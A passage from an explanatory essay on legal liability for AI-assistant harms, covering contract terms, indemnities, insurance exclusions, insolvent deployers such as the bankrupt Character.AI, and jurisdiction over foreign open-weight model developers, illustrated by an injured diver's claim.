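Her contract with the agency is a greater obstacle. If a court treats the assistant as a service, the agency's terms may limit a negligence claim in some states, and an arbitration clause may keep her out of court. Such terms bind her only if the agency presented them properly. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to send a dispute over xAI's subscriptions to arbitration because the notice on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

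If the diver wins $1,000,000 from the developer, the developer may claim that sum back from the agency under an indemnity. The contract then determines which company bears the loss, provided the agency can pay. If it cannot, the developer bears the loss.

### Insurance

A small deployer will usually depend on its insurer to pay a large claim. Many American businesses have a general liability policy, which covers bodily injury to customers and others. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes injuries arising from generative AI. If an agency's insurer adds that wording at renewal, the policy might not cover the diver's claim, even though it still covers a customer who trips in the agency's office.

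Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because if 10,000 businesses use the same model, one flaw could cause claims against many of them in the same month. Insurers can normally spread the risk of accidents because one business's accident does not make another's more likely. They also cannot price the risk well if developers do not disclose how often their models fail.

In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer specialist policies through a company called Armilla for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer that tests a model before covering it might catch problems a travel agency would miss, though it could also refuse to insure the riskiest products.

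Farrer & Co advises deployers to ask whether their AI provider is insured, because a promise to pay is worth little if the provider cannot keep it. Developers should ask deployers the same question, since they rely on deployers' indemnities. EU lawmakers have required the Commission to report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

### When the deployer cannot pay

A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes also has less reason to prevent it. Suppose the agency in the worked example has only 100,000 in assets and no insurance, and the developer has made the fix. If the agency skips the check, it has a 5% chance of losing 100,000, an expected cost of 5,000. The check costs 15,000, so the agency skips it, even under the fault rule.

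Joint liability partly solves this problem by making the developer pay the remaining 900,000. The developer then expects to pay 45,000 a year without the check and 22,500 with it. It would save money by paying the 15,000 for the check, or by refusing to supply agencies that do not run one. Under several liability it would have much less reason to do either, and the injured person would bear most of the loss.

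Character.AI is a recent example of a company with a large liability problem running short of money. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million. The sale still needs a court's approval.

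American bankruptcy law normally pauses lawsuits against a bankrupt company. People with injury claims usually rank behind lenders with security over its assets, and share what is left with other creditors. The buyer at a bankruptcy auction often takes the business free of most earlier claims, which then attach to the sale money. For a family that had not yet settled, a claim against a solvent company further up the chain could be worth far more than one against Character.AI, so the *Garcia* ruling that let the claim against Google proceed had practical value.

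Asbestos victims faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Johns-Manville, to which the *Webb* jury gave the largest share of fault, had filed for bankruptcy in 1982. A trust set up to pay its victims has paid only a small fraction of the value of each claim. The Product Liability Directive permits EU countries to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, but it does not require them to create any.

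### Developers beyond a court's practical reach

A solvent developer is little help if the injured person cannot bring it before a court. Suppose an American travel agency builds its assistant on weights that a Chinese company has published for anyone to download. The diver can sue the agency at home, but to sue the developer there, she has to show that the developer has enough connection with the state for the court to hear the case.

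In *Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that it would be unreasonable to make Asahi, a Japanese valve maker, defend a claim for recourse in California. A motorcyclist was badly injured there, and his wife was killed, when a tyre lost air. He sued the Taiwanese maker of the inner tube, which in turn claimed against Asahi for supplying the valve. The motorcyclist then settled, leaving only the claim for recourse.

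An American agency would have a better argument than the Taiwanese company, because courts give more weight to the interests of a local claimant. The diver's argument would be better still. But the developer could cite *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), in which a worker injured in New Jersey could not sue an English manufacturer there because it had not aimed its sales at that state. Publishing weights for the whole world does not obviously target any one state. If the developer also sells paid access to American customers, a court might find the necessary connection. Even then, the claimant might have to persuade a court in China to enforce the judgment.

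In Europe, a claimant can sue a foreign developer's importer or authorised representative only if one exists. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but exempts developers of open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. The developers of many downloadable models may therefore have no representative, in which case the diver would have to rely on her claim against the agency.

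The most the agency gives up by choosing such a model is about a year's fees. Common open-source licences disclaim all liability, but a paid developer's standard terms would have capped the agency's contract claim at about that amount. The diver loses much more, because that cap would not have limited her claim against a developer she could reach. If the agency is small and its insurer excludes AI, there may be nobody left who can pay her.
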